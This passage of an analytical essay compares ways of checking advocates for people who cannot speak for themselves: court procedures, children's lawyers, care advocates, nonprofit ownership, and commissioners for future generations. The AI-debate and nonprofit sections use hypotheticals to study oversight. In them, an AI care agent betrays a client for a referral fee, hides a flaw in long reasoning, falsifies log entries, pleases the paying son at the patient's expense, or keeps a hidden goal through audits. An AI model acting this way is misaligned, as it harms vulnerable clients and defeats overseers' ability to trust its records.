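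*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) varied what each party knew about the decisive fact. When one party knew it and the opponent had no clue to it, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered it more often. When the opponent had a clue, the adversarial procedure did better, presumably because the opponent knew what to ask. A companion paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000), looked at cases where the fact stayed hidden. Judges in adversarial hearings were more inclined to split the money equally in these cases, which would suit a party who had hidden something serious.

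The referral fee in the physiotherapy case is the first kind of fact, because the provider knows about it and neither the woman nor her son has any hint of it. These results suggest that a second advocate who only opposes the provider in court would probably miss the fee, and that an official who can demand every commercial contract would be more likely to find it. A tip from an auditor or a pharmacist would change that, because the advocate would then know which contract to ask for.

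Economic theory doesn't favour one procedure outright either. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a judge who sees only each side's best piece of evidence with one who averages all of it, and find that neither is always better. Suppose there are ten documents about the physiotherapy. Nine routine letters each count 1 point toward loyalty, and one instruction from the provider counts 9 points toward betrayal. The averaging judge gets 0 and leans neither way. The other judge compares 9 with 1 and leans heavily toward betrayal. If the instruction is what it seems, she is right, and the averaging judge has missed the betrayal because the routine letters cancelled out the instruction. But if an advocate has misread the instruction, she has relied heavily on a mistake.

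These experiments are a weak basis for choosing a court system. Students may not behave like practising lawyers or ordinary citizens, and each student lawyer had only one case. Diamond and Zeisel point out that a real lawyer with a full caseload might turn to a client with better prospects if the early evidence was bad, which would reverse the main finding. They also think the researchers exaggerated the contrast between the two systems, since opposing lawyers contest cases in Europe too and strong American judges ask questions. None of the student lawyers had a client who couldn't speak, and they could buy facts from a list, which may not include the facts that matter in a betrayal.

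### Training children's lawyers

Field studies use real cases, but they make it harder to tell what an advocate achieved. The best designed is probably *Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children* (Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), which covers 264 lawyers in Georgia and Washington State who represented 4,274 children in child-protection cases. The researchers randomly chose which lawyers in each district would receive training, and courts then appointed trained and untrained lawyers in rotation. The training began with two days on skills such as understanding the child's world and assessing safety, followed by about two and a half years of coaching and group meetings.

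Overall, children represented by trained lawyers were no more likely to reach permanency, which means leaving care for a lasting home with parents, relatives or adopters. But in Washington they were 40% more likely to reach it within their first six months in care. The study found no such effect in Georgia, or in either state for children who got their lawyers after six months.

Splitting two states into two periods gives four results. If the training did nothing and the four results were independent, there would be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. The Washington result therefore needs repeating, though it is promising and plausible, since a good lawyer can probably do the most for a child who could go home quickly. QIC-ChildRep's *Children's Justice*, by the University of Michigan team behind the training, makes a stronger claim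 than the evaluation supports. It says the team demonstrated more efficient case handling, with savings large enough to justify better representation.

Both groups of children had lawyers, so the study can't show what a child loses by having none. Permanency also has the usual weakness of an outcome metric, since a lawyer who hurried a boy back to a violent father would have scored well on it. QIC-ChildRep itself finds it troubling to judge children's lawyers by results that the state wants, and says a child facing the loss of his family deserves a lawyer whether or not it improves those results.

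Most of these lawyers spent less than a fifth of their working time on children's cases, and two-thirds had no psychologist or psychiatrist to consult. In Georgia, the trained lawyers reported meeting their clients more often and talking to more of the people involved. In Washington, the trained lawyers reported spending more time working out a theory of the case and making more attempts to settle. The researchers compared 49 behaviours and opinions, so two or three differences could be due to chance. All the answers were also self-reported.

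Later work has been more favourable but is less independent. In Flint, Michigan, QIC-ChildRep randomly assigned teams of a lawyer and a social worker to represent children, and its own report, *QIC Empirical Research & Policy Recommendations*, reports substantial benefits for children, families and the government. In 2021, Washington's legislature decided to extend a pilot of lawyers for children in care to every county, based on early findings. In an evaluation published by Washington Courts, the lawyers often recorded that they had opposed unwanted school moves or argued for the home the child wanted. A young child in care may have nobody else who would do this.

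### What he wants and what is good for him

Washington's lawyers generally argue for what the child wants. Georgia's lawyers at that time mixed this with **best-interests** advocacy, in which the advocate decides what would be good for the child and argues for that. QIC-ChildRep expected training to make lawyers in both states listen more closely to children's wishes. It seems to have done the opposite in Washington, where trained lawyers reported significantly less agreement between their court arguments and the child's stated wishes than untrained lawyers did.

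QIC-ChildRep suggests several explanations. Lawyers who had learned about trauma may have trusted a child's judgement less, or talked the child into a different position. Untrained lawyers may have departed from children's wishes just as often without noticing or admitting it. Nobody has tested these explanations. In any case, an advocate who understands a child better may not argue more faithfully for what the child wants.

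For the man who has had a stroke, a wishes advocate would make the best case for going home, while a best-interests advocate might decide that the care home is safer. A verifier can check the wishes advocate fairly easily by recording what the man says and comparing it with what she tells the judge. A best-interests advocate is much harder to check, because a report recommending the council's care home could read the same whether she is right, lazy or too friendly with the council.

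Arguing for a person's wishes also has limits. A woman with advanced dementia may express no wish about physiotherapy, and a four-year-old may want to stay with a parent who beats him. The man may be asking for a house that was demolished in 1980. When someone can express a wish but may be wrong about what is good for them, it is probably safest to have one advocate argue for their wishes and another for their interests. The judge then hears the disagreement, which a single advocate in both roles would settle privately before the hearing.

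### Volunteers and capacity advocates

Many American courts also appoint volunteers, called court-appointed special advocates or CASAs, to speak for a child's best interests. A volunteer usually has only one or two cases, so she can spend far more time with a child than most lawyers can. The measured results have been disappointing. Osborne and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of CASA on Child Permanency Outcomes*, studied more than 31,000 children in Texas. Children with a volunteer were less likely to end up in a permanent home. They were also less likely to return to their parents, though those who did not return were more likely to be adopted.

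This may be because judges give volunteers the hardest cases, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for that. If the volunteers did cause it, they may have kept children out of dangerous homes, or they may have been too quick to prefer a comfortable adoptive family to a poor mother. We can't tell which from the Texas figures.

England and Wales have an advocate for people like the man who has had a stroke. When someone lacks capacity and has no suitable friend or relative to consult, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the NHS or a council to appoint an Independent Mental Capacity Advocate (IMCA) before certain serious decisions, including those about major medical treatment and long-term moves to a care home. The IMCA can meet the person in private, read relevant records and write a report, which the decision-maker must consider but doesn't have to follow. The IMCA both conveys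 the person's wishes and questions whether the plan is in their interests.

A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2014 heard good accounts of IMCAs' work, but referral rates varied widely between areas, by more than differences in population seemed to explain. In some places, professionals evidently weren't referring people who had a right to an advocate. Referral is the weak point because the body that wants to move the man also has to call in someone to question the move, and he won't complain if it doesn't.

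The woman with dementia would not normally get an IMCA, because she has a son. The law treats a relative as a safeguard, which is right for most families but leaves her unprotected if he acts against her interests. Councils may appoint an IMCA for someone who has relatives, but only once someone suspects abuse or neglect.

### England's Pathfinder courts

Family courts in England and Wales have been moving away from adversarial hearings in disputes between separated parents. In the Pathfinder courts, which began in Dorset and North Wales in February 2022, a court social worker gathers information at the start of the case, hears the child's views and writes a Child Impact Report. Domestic-abuse services can contribute to the report. The judge can then often decide with fewer hearings.

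*Private Law Pathfinder Pilot Process Evaluation and Exploratory Financial Analysis* (Barlow, Richardson Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 67 professionals in the two pilot areas and two areas that still used the old process. The interviewees thought Pathfinder was quicker, heard children earlier and was less of an ordeal for victims of domestic abuse. Pathfinder cases cost about 5% less in Dorset than cases in the English comparison court, and 1% less in North Wales than in the Welsh one. These savings could disappear if cases under the old process had averaged one hearing fewer than the researchers estimated. The evaluation did not examine Pathfinder's effect on court outcomes.

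For a later study, published in the Ministry of Justice's *Private Law Pathfinder Pilot* (2026), researchers interviewed 25 mothers, 13 fathers, one grandparent and nine children, the youngest aged six, about their experience, according to the Transparency Project, a charity that explains the family courts. A summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, *Insights from the Private Law Pathfinder Pilot* (2026), says many parents felt that judges and court social workers had heard them. Today's Family Lawyer's *MoJ releases update on Pathfinder programme for private law reform* says backlogs in pilot areas have halved.

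Shorter waits and a feeling of having been heard benefit families, but they don't show whether the early report was right. In the laboratory, neutral lawyers passed on whatever mixture of facts they had found first, including any bias in it. If a frightened seven-year-old says nothing to the social worker in the first weeks, a process built around the early report could reach a decision without his account. A useful test would give a second social worker a random sample of finished cases and count how often she finds something serious that the report missed.

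### Debate between AI systems

AI debate is an adversarial hearing in which the advocates are AI models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Developers can train the models to win. Proponents of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so honest arguments will tend to win.

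Two studies from 2024 were the first broad tests of debate with modern language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had two models argue over questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. Software checked whether each quotation came from the story. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debaters' help. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of questions. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for an answer picked at random. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed.

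*Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* reports a similar effect with human experts. In its experiments, people made better decisions when they heard from two competing experts, even though they didn't know which of them had an incentive to tell the truth.

Results from 2025 are more uneven. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Compared with a single AI adviser, debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, but by 15% for people who already held mainstream views and only 5% for sceptics. A judge who is sure that dementia patients don't benefit from physiotherapy may be similarly hard to persuade. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one. When the systems were 400 points apart on a chess-style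 rating scale, a gap at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about 9%, debate succeeded 52% of the time. The other three kinds of oversight they tested succeeded 9% to 14% of the time.

Debate can also fail when an argument is too long to check. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest human debater could build a complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. A care agent could easily do this by justifying cancelled physiotherapy with forty steps of reasoning about fatigue scores, travel times and waiting lists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate in 2025 that avoids the problem in theory, but their proof relies on assumptions that a dispute over someone's care may not satisfy.

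Khan's judges had two advantages that a judge of the woman's care would lack. First, they could trust the text that the quotations came from. Software that checks a quotation against the agent's log can confirm only that the log contains those words, so a false entry would pass. Second, Khan's questions had right answers. A judge of the woman's care could establish that the sessions frightened her and that her legs were getting stronger, but not how much fear the added strength would justify.

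Debate would therefore be more useful for questions about loyalty than for questions about welfare. Whether the agent would have stopped the sessions without the referral fee is a factual question, and the two models could argue over the provider's instructions and over what happens when a tester removes the fee. The judge could find that the agent betrayed her even if nobody can agree on how much physiotherapy she should have. A debate also requires one model to argue that the agent betrayed her, whatever that model's own assessment. Families would not think to ask an ordinary adviser to do this every week.

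### Two advocates who make the same mistake

A second advocate adds less than it seems to if she overlooks the same things as the first. Let *p* be the chance that each advocate misses a betrayal, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. Then

chance that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two advocates each miss 30% of betrayals and their errors are independent, 9% of betrayals will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, that share rises to 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.21, or about 26%, so adding the second advocate barely reduces the number missed.

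| Advocates | Betrayals that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Two, independent | 9% |
| Two, correlated at 0.8 | 26% |
| Ten, who share one judgement 80% of the time and otherwise judge independently | 24% |
| One, plus an independent volunteer who misses 60% | 18% |

The last row is the most useful in practice. A volunteer who overlooks most betrayals adds more than a skilled advocate who thinks like the first advocate, as long as the volunteer's mistakes are independent of the first advocate's.

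More advocates also make more false accusations. If two advocates each wrongly accuse 5% of loyal agents and their errors are independent, at least one of them will accuse 9.75%. The likelihood ratio of an accusation falls from 14 (0.70 / 0.05) to about 9 (0.91 / 0.0975). That is reasonable if the second advocate raises the share of betrayals caught from 70% to 91%, but not if it raises it only to 74%.

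Two copies of the same model are likely to share errors, and choosing a model from another company may help less than a buyer expects. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The study didn't test whether models miss the same betrayals, but its results are a reason not to assume that models from different companies err independently.

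A verifier can measure the correlation between the two advocates' errors directly. She could plant a betrayal in each of 200 invented case files and give the files to both advocates separately. If each advocate misses the betrayal in 60 files, both would miss it in about 18 of the same files if their errors were independent, and in about 52 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

Giving two advocates the same records can be worse than building them on the same model. If the agent leaves the clinic's renewal form out of the file, a human lawyer and an AI advocate who read that file will both miss it, however differently they think. The second advocate should therefore start from different material, such as the clinic's own list, and should visit the woman before reading anything the agent wrote. The planted case files wouldn't reveal this problem unless some of them had pages missing.

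Two advocates with different models and different records can still both favour the provider if it pays them. Winterbourne View controlled patients' access to their advocate. A provider that pays for an advocate has subtler control, because it can drop one who objects too often, as companies can drop their auditors. It could even choose two rival AI advocates that rarely find fault with it, then advertise that every household has both. If a public body chose the second advocate and paid for it through a levy on all providers, the provider could no longer threaten to drop that advocate, but it would still have its own reasons for cutting the woman's care.

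## Nonprofit care providers and the theory of contract failure

A provider has less reason to cut someone's care if the people who control it can't keep the money saved. This is the idea behind nonprofit care homes, nurseries and hospitals. A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it, a rule lawyers call the **nondistribution constraint**. If the rule works, it protects people who can't complain, even when no inspector or advocate is watching.

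Henry Hansmann, an American law professor, made the standard case for this in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). His argument runs as follows:

1. Buyers can't judge the quality of some services, even after paying. A donor to famine relief can't see whether the food arrived, and a son can't see how often the night staff turned his mother in bed.
2. A profit-seeking provider can cut the part that nobody sees, charge the same price and keep the difference. Hansmann called this **contract failure**, because a buyer can't enforce a promise if he can't tell that the provider has broken it.
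3. The people who run a nonprofit may not pocket the difference.
4. They therefore gain less from cheating, so a buyer who can't judge quality has a reason to prefer a nonprofit.

This argument doesn't depend on anyone being kind. If skipping the night checks saves $40,000 a year, the owner of a for-profit home can keep the money, while the director of a nonprofit home has to leave it in the home's accounts.

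### Nursing homes and day care

If contract failure were severe in elderly care, we might expect nonprofits to dominate the market, but they don't. Permut, another professor, surveyed people in New Haven by telephone and concluded that they were often unaware of which organisations were nonprofit and didn't see much difference in trustworthiness. Hansmann (1981), in *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise*, replied that Permut had misread both the theory and his own survey. When Permut asked whether a nonprofit would treat them more fairly and honestly, 42% said yes and only 12% said no. (A clear majority also thought that Yale University was run for profit, which Hansmann found amusing.)

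But Hansmann concluded that contract failure in nursing homes and day care was modest, though much worse than in the market for cucumbers or machine screws, where nonprofits hardly exist. About five in six private nursing homes and 57% of day-care centres were for-profit, so most customers evidently didn't think contract failure was bad enough to rule out for-profit firms. In Permut's survey, 28% of people said they would care whether a nursing home was nonprofit, and 55% said they would not.

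Hansmann's main reason was that people who buy a service for themselves can judge it much better than a donor can judge famine relief. That is true of the woman's capable neighbour but not of the woman with dementia. Her son chooses the service but never receives it, so his position is much closer to the donor's. Hansmann allowed for customers "too aged, infirm, inexperienced, or insecure" to trust their own judgement, and said nonprofit status might matter more to them.

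In day care, too, the parent pays and the child receives the care. Hansmann cites a survey by James Newton, who asked 119 users of childcare what type of provider they had chosen. Only 8% said they didn't know. Of the parents who expressed an opinion, 55% found it difficult to judge the quality of their children's care. They trusted nonprofits somewhat more, but chose mainly by differences in price and quality they could see.

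Market shares are a poor measure of contract failure. A nonprofit can't sell stock to investors, so it may be slow to open new homes even where families want them. Also, a family that doesn't know to worry about the night checks won't look for a provider with less reason to skip them.

### Pay, rent and an easier life

The nondistribution constraint forbids dividends but allows salaries. A director could take the $40,000 as a raise, and a regulator would have to prove that her pay was unreasonable. She could also take it in the form of an easier job, by hiring fewer night staff and having fewer rotas to organise.

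A founder could also rent the building to his own nonprofit at an inflated price. Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, studied such payments in Illinois, where nursing homes often buy property and management services from companies with the same owners. They estimated that 63% of the homes' profits were hidden in inflated payments to these companies. Most of the homes were for-profit, but the same method would work for the founder of a nonprofit unless someone compares the rent with market rates.

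A devoted manager may cheat for the organisation's sake. UT Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) describes a study of how managers report the share of a charity's spending that goes to its programmes. Lower-paid managers were much more likely to inflate this figure than higher-paid managers who cared equally about the mission. Chan, one of the researchers, thinks they felt that their financial sacrifice gave them moral licence to do it. Low pay at a nonprofit is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Penalties on the organisation deterred lower-paid managers better than penalties on the manager, while penalties on the manager worked better at higher-paying nonprofits.

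A different objection is that donors and customers need different things. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, Ellman accepts a version of contract failure as part of the explanation for charities that depend on donations, because donors need assurance about where their money goes. But he thinks it confuses the analysis of nonprofits that exist to serve their customers, which he calls mutual benefit nonprofits. A mutual run by its customers would not necessarily help the woman with dementia, though, because if the families of 50,000 clients jointly owned the company behind her agent, her son would have the vote instead of her.

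### The argument that nonprofits cheat too

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory*, published in the *American Business Law Journal* in spring 2026, rejects most of Hansmann's argument. It argues that comparing a nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's gain is a mistake, because each manager compares cheating with not cheating. It concludes that both will provide poor care, since poor care takes less effort and money and so gives either manager more income or leisure.

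The article also argues that a home can't overcharge buyers, because they can see prices even though they can't see quality. If they expect poor care, they will pay only what poor care is worth. A home that does the night checks then loses money on every resident, and competition forces both nonprofits and for-profits down to the lowest quality.

The article also denies that nonprofit status works as a signal. A signal separates honest providers from dishonest ones only if the honest ones give up less to send it. A badly run provider that would have made few profits anyway gives up very little by becoming a nonprofit, so bad providers can adopt the form as easily as good ones. The article grants that nonprofits give some of their resources away, which makes some of their dealings trustworthy, but buyers usually can't tell which ones.

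The point about comparing managers is correct, but the conclusion follows only if managers have nothing to lose by cheating. In an invented example, skipping a night check is worth $40 to a for-profit owner and $5, in saved effort, to a nonprofit manager. Both also face deterrents, such as a bad conscience or the risk that a nurse will talk. If these are equivalent to losing $10, the owner cheats and the nonprofit manager doesn't. If they vary evenly from $0 to $50 across managers, 80% of the owners and 10% of the nonprofit managers will cheat. Hansmann's comparison was therefore reasonable, because the size of the gain affects whether it outweighs the deterrents.

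The argument about price is harder to answer, and it is strongest where families pay for care themselves and can choose freely. But Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for most American nursing home residents at rates that states set. A home that skips night checks gets the same rate as one that does them, so competition doesn't push the price down to the cost of poor care. Donations also let some nonprofits spend more on residents than they charge.

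Eggleston (2024), in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*, defends nonprofit status as a signal. She models a government deciding whether to provide a service itself or hire someone else, and finds that hiring a nonprofit can be best when its mission credibly signals that it will follow the spirit of the contract in unforeseen situations. This would be valuable for the woman with dementia, since no contract can list everything that might frighten her. But critics dispute whether nonprofit status is a credible signal, and Eggleston's model can't settle the matter because it assumes the signal is credible.

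Reputation might also make nonprofits unnecessary. Vlassopoulos, an economist at the University of Southampton, showed in a 2009 model that when providers can sustain reputations, for-profit firms are the better choice and quality is high. Hwang and Lund think that contract failure explained nonprofit businesses well for decades but no longer does, because the world has changed (*A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They may be right about colleges, which graduates can discuss for years, but a reputation for night checks depends on somebody finding out whether the checks happened.

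### Evidence from nursing homes

*Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, all statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes, and in 3, all favoured for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results or found no significant differences. In the pooled results, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff and fewer pressure ulcers, with an odds ratio of 0.91. If 10% of residents in for-profit homes had ulcers, that would mean about 9.2% in nonprofit homes. The differences in physical restraint and in inspectors' findings were not significant.

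A gap of 0.8 percentage points matters across a country, but a son can infer very little from it about a particular home. Ownership also might not be the cause, because the pooled studies were observational and adjusted to different degrees for how ill the residents were. If nonprofits attract richer and healthier residents, their residents will have fewer ulcers even with identical care.

Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) dealt with this better in *Effect of Nursing Home Ownership on the Quality of Post-Acute Care*. They studied Medicare patients who entered nursing homes in 2004 and early 2005, and imitated random assignment by using how much closer each patient lived to the nearest nonprofit home than to the nearest for-profit one. People tend to use a home near where they live, and this difference in distance probably has little to do with how ill they are. Patients in nonprofit homes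 had fewer hospital stays within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and daily functioning. The method would still mislead if nonprofits cluster in neighbourhoods where people are healthier. The data on mobility and pain also came from the homes' own assessments, though the data on hospital stays did not.

More specifically, contract failure theory predicts that nonprofits should do better mainly where families can't see the quality of care. Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012) tested this in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* by separating aspects of nursing-home care that are easy for customers to observe from those that are hard to observe. Their results broadly support the prediction. Differences in residents' health would not obviously produce this pattern. If for-profit homes merely had sicker residents, we would expect them to look worse on many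 measures, including those that families can easily observe.

The most alarming study concerns private equity funds, which usually buy companies with borrowed money and aim to resell them within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used Medicare records to follow short-stay patients in American nursing homes. After private equity firms bought homes, the homes admitted lower-risk patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made the new owners look better than they were. The study therefore also used patients' distance from the homes to separate the effect of the home from the effect of who went there. It estimated that going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by 11%. Staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

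This result is more convincing than most because a death is much harder to leave out of a record than a fall. But the comparison group was all other homes, most of them also for-profit, so the study shows that owners with a very strong financial motive can do serious harm, not that every for-profit home does. The estimate also applies only to short-stay patients whose choice of home depended on distance, many of whom could speak for themselves. If the theory is right, the harm to long-stay residents with dementia could be greater, but the study didn't test this.

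### Wales removes profit from children's care

In Wales, councils have relied on for-profit companies for most places in children's homes. The Health and Social Care (Wales) Act 2025 will largely end this, for foster-care agencies as well as homes:

| From | Rule |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | New providers must be nonprofit |
| April 2027 | Existing for-profit providers may not expand |
| April 2030 | Councils need ministers' approval for any new placement with a for-profit provider |

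The Welsh government wanted public money for children's care to go back into that care, and said that children in care had objected to companies profiting from them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2022 that the biggest providers of children's homes in Great Britain had made operating margins averaging 22.6%. A place typically cost £3,830 a week, so that margin comes to roughly £870 per child per week. But the authority advised against banning for-profit care, because councils were already short of suitable places and a ban could make the shortage worse.

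It is too early to say whether the Act has helped children. The first rule has been in force for only a few months, and it affects only new providers. Companies could close or sell their homes long before 2030, so the early signs to watch are the number of places available and how far councils have to send children from home. A child who moves from a decent for-profit home in Swansea to a nonprofit one 150 miles away may be worse off.

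The Act will also be an unusually good test of contract failure. When providers choose to be nonprofit, any difference in quality could come from the rule against distributing profits or from the sort of people who choose to work under it. In Wales every provider will have to be nonprofit or leave, so the form will no longer signal what sort of people run a home. If the homes that convert improve, the incentive probably matters. Researchers would have to track the homes that leave, though, because if the worst ones close, average quality will rise even if no home improves.

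### OpenAI's restructuring

A family that wants an AI advocate for a relative could face the same choice between types of provider. A nonprofit is the simplest. Another is a **public benefit corporation** (PBC), a company that can pay dividends to shareholders but also names a public benefit in its charter. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit.

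OpenAI shows how much depends on the legal details. It began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The arm's operating agreement put the duty to the mission, safe artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity, ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and end the nonprofit's control. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) objected that a company may abandon nonprofit purposes only under specific conditions, which probably weren't met. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It converted the arm into a PBC that October, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors and received a stake of about 26%.

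Before this outcome, the campaign Not For Private Gain had warned that a PBC's directors would have no duty to put the mission above investors' interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured terms that partly addressed this concern. The directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, but they may balance it against profit on other questions. A committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model on safety or security grounds.

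This probably would not help the woman with dementia. If OpenAI ran her agent and the agent slightly favoured home-care firms that paid referral fees, most people would call that a commercial matter, and directors could weigh her interests against the revenue. She could not enforce even that balancing, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it, generally those with at least 2% of the shares. The law also says that directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit.

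According to LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA makes a related criticism in the paper *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*. Goldblatt argues that Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI already had one and used the form to legitimise profit. The structure therefore creates friction, in Goldblatt's view, but on the wrong occasions.

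The foundation's control also has a weakness that the nondistribution constraint doesn't fix. The directors can't pocket OpenAI's profits, but the foundation can spend its share on good causes. If referral fees added $1 billion to OpenAI's value, the foundation's stake would rise by about $260 million, and the directors could sincerely believe that grants from that money would do more good than a few thousand physiotherapy sessions. The underpaid managers who inflated their charities' figures had much the same excuse.

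Scholars disagree about how well nonprofit control works in general. Lund and Hwang think insulating a business from shareholders can make it more stable and more faithful to its purpose. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is It Really About Purpose?* (2025) replies that such accounts often oversimplify or mischaracterise nonprofit control.

### A nonprofit that rents its model

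A small charity that wanted to offer AI advocates could hardly afford to train a leading model, so it would probably rent one from a commercial laboratory. The three arrangements would then compare like this:

| Provider | Who may profit from cutting care | Who shapes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with its own model | Nobody in control, except through pay or inflated contracts | The nonprofit |
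| Public benefit corporation | Its shareholders | The company |
| Nonprofit with a rented model | Nobody in control of the nonprofit, but the laboratory's investors profit from its fees | Mostly the laboratory |

The charity would have little reason to tell the agent to steer clients toward a particular home-care firm, which is an advantage. But the charity can't judge the quality of the model it rents, so contract failure reappears between the charity and the laboratory. The laboratory could substitute a cheaper model that reads discharge letters less accurately, and a charity with 500 clients might not notice. The charity might also be tempted to choose a cheaper model itself, since families couldn't see the difference and it could spend the savings on helping more of them.

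More fundamentally, the nondistribution constraint works by removing a person's reason to cheat, so it can restrain a director who would like the $40,000. An AI model receives no dividends whether a nonprofit or a company runs it, and its goals depend on its training. If a nonprofit trained its agent on the son's star ratings, the agent could learn to please him at his mother's expense, just as it would at a for-profit company. A model could also have a hidden goal that the laboratory's audits missed, and the charity's lawyers would have no way of knowing.

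The evidence from nursing homes also doesn't carry over directly to AI agents. Some of the nonprofits' advantage may come from employing more carers, or from attracting people who wanted to work for a charity. That kind of self-selection doesn't apply to AI models, and a charity and a for-profit firm could rent the same one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 3% of agents are disloyal because the provider instructs them to be and, independently, 2% because of something they learned in training. About 4.9% are then disloyal. If nonprofit status cuts the 3% to 1%, the total falls to about 3.0%, and two-thirds of what remains comes from training. Choosing a nonprofit would therefore be worthwhile, but a verifier would still have to test the model and retest it whenever the laboratory changed it. A charity could insist in its contract on advance notice of each change and the right to keep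 the old version while an outside auditor compares the two. A small charity probably would not get those terms alone, but a hundred buying together might.

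## Commissioners for future generations: judging advocates whose results come after their judges have died

A charity can find out within months whether a new model serves its clients worse than the old one, but it may take a century to see the effects of advice from an advocate for people not yet born. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each appointed an official to represent future generations, and the three offices have differed greatly in their powers and in what became of them.

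### Israel's informal veto

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. World Future Council (2016), a foundation that promotes such laws, reproduces a paper on how the commission worked. An ad hoc parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee. The commission could initiate bills, and its areas of work included the environment, natural resources and science.

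The World Future Council argues that the commission also had an informal veto, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, a short profile of the office. The commission could delay a bill while it studied the bill's effects. A long enough delay can kill a bill that has to pass by a deadline, such as a budget.

An informal veto leaves little evidence of what it achieved. A minister who expects a delay may redraft a bill before the commission says anything, and nobody records why. So it is hard to point to an Israeli law that is better because of the commission.

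Shoham's term ended in 2006. The Knesset appointed no successor and abolished the office in 2010. FDSD, a charity that worked on democracy and sustainable development, quotes a researcher's explanation that members resented the office's cost and its authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that the office had gone beyond providing facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad". The complaint was partly fair, because an advocate who can't consult his clients has to rely on moral judgement about what they would want. Members could not check whether future Israelis would agree with Shoham's judgement.

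### Hungary's ombudsman

Individual Hungarian MPs had been proposing an ombudsman for future generations since 2001. Parliament agreed to create one in December 2007 and held three failed votes before it filled the post, according to an OECD presentation. In May 2008 it elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer and former public prosecutor (FDSD, 2014), to a six-year term.

*The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) describes the commissioner's powers as strong and very specific. According to Converge, a sustainability project, the office had full access to official information but no administrative power. Fülöp, the commissioner, could therefore find out a great deal about a harmful project but generally had to persuade someone else to stop it.

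Fülöp's office received 600 complaints and 30 draft laws in its first 14 months, according to The Solutions Journal. The complaints came from living people, and many people who complain about a factory or a road are worried about their own street. Fülöp told the journal he was particularly proud of his office's statement on a biomass power plant planned at Szerencs, near the Tokaj wine region. The plant does not appear to have been built, but residents and environmental groups were also fighting it, so we can't say how much he contributed. Future Hungarians might also have preferred the plant to whatever replaced it.

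In January 2012, a new law merged the office into the general ombudsman's. Fülöp left that August, before his term ended. His successors are deputies to the general ombudsman, but they keep some special powers and a constitutional mandate (Bándi 2020, *Interests of Future Generations, Environmental Protection and the Fundamental Law*).

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill take Israel and Hungary as signs that offices with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election. Israel fits this quite well, but Hungary fits less well because Fülöp had no veto and the government reorganised the other ombudsmen at the same time.

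If powerful offices tend not to last, an office's survival is poor evidence that its commissioner is loyal to future generations, because ministers have no reason to abolish the office of a commissioner who never obstructs anyone.

### Who checks the Welsh commissioner?

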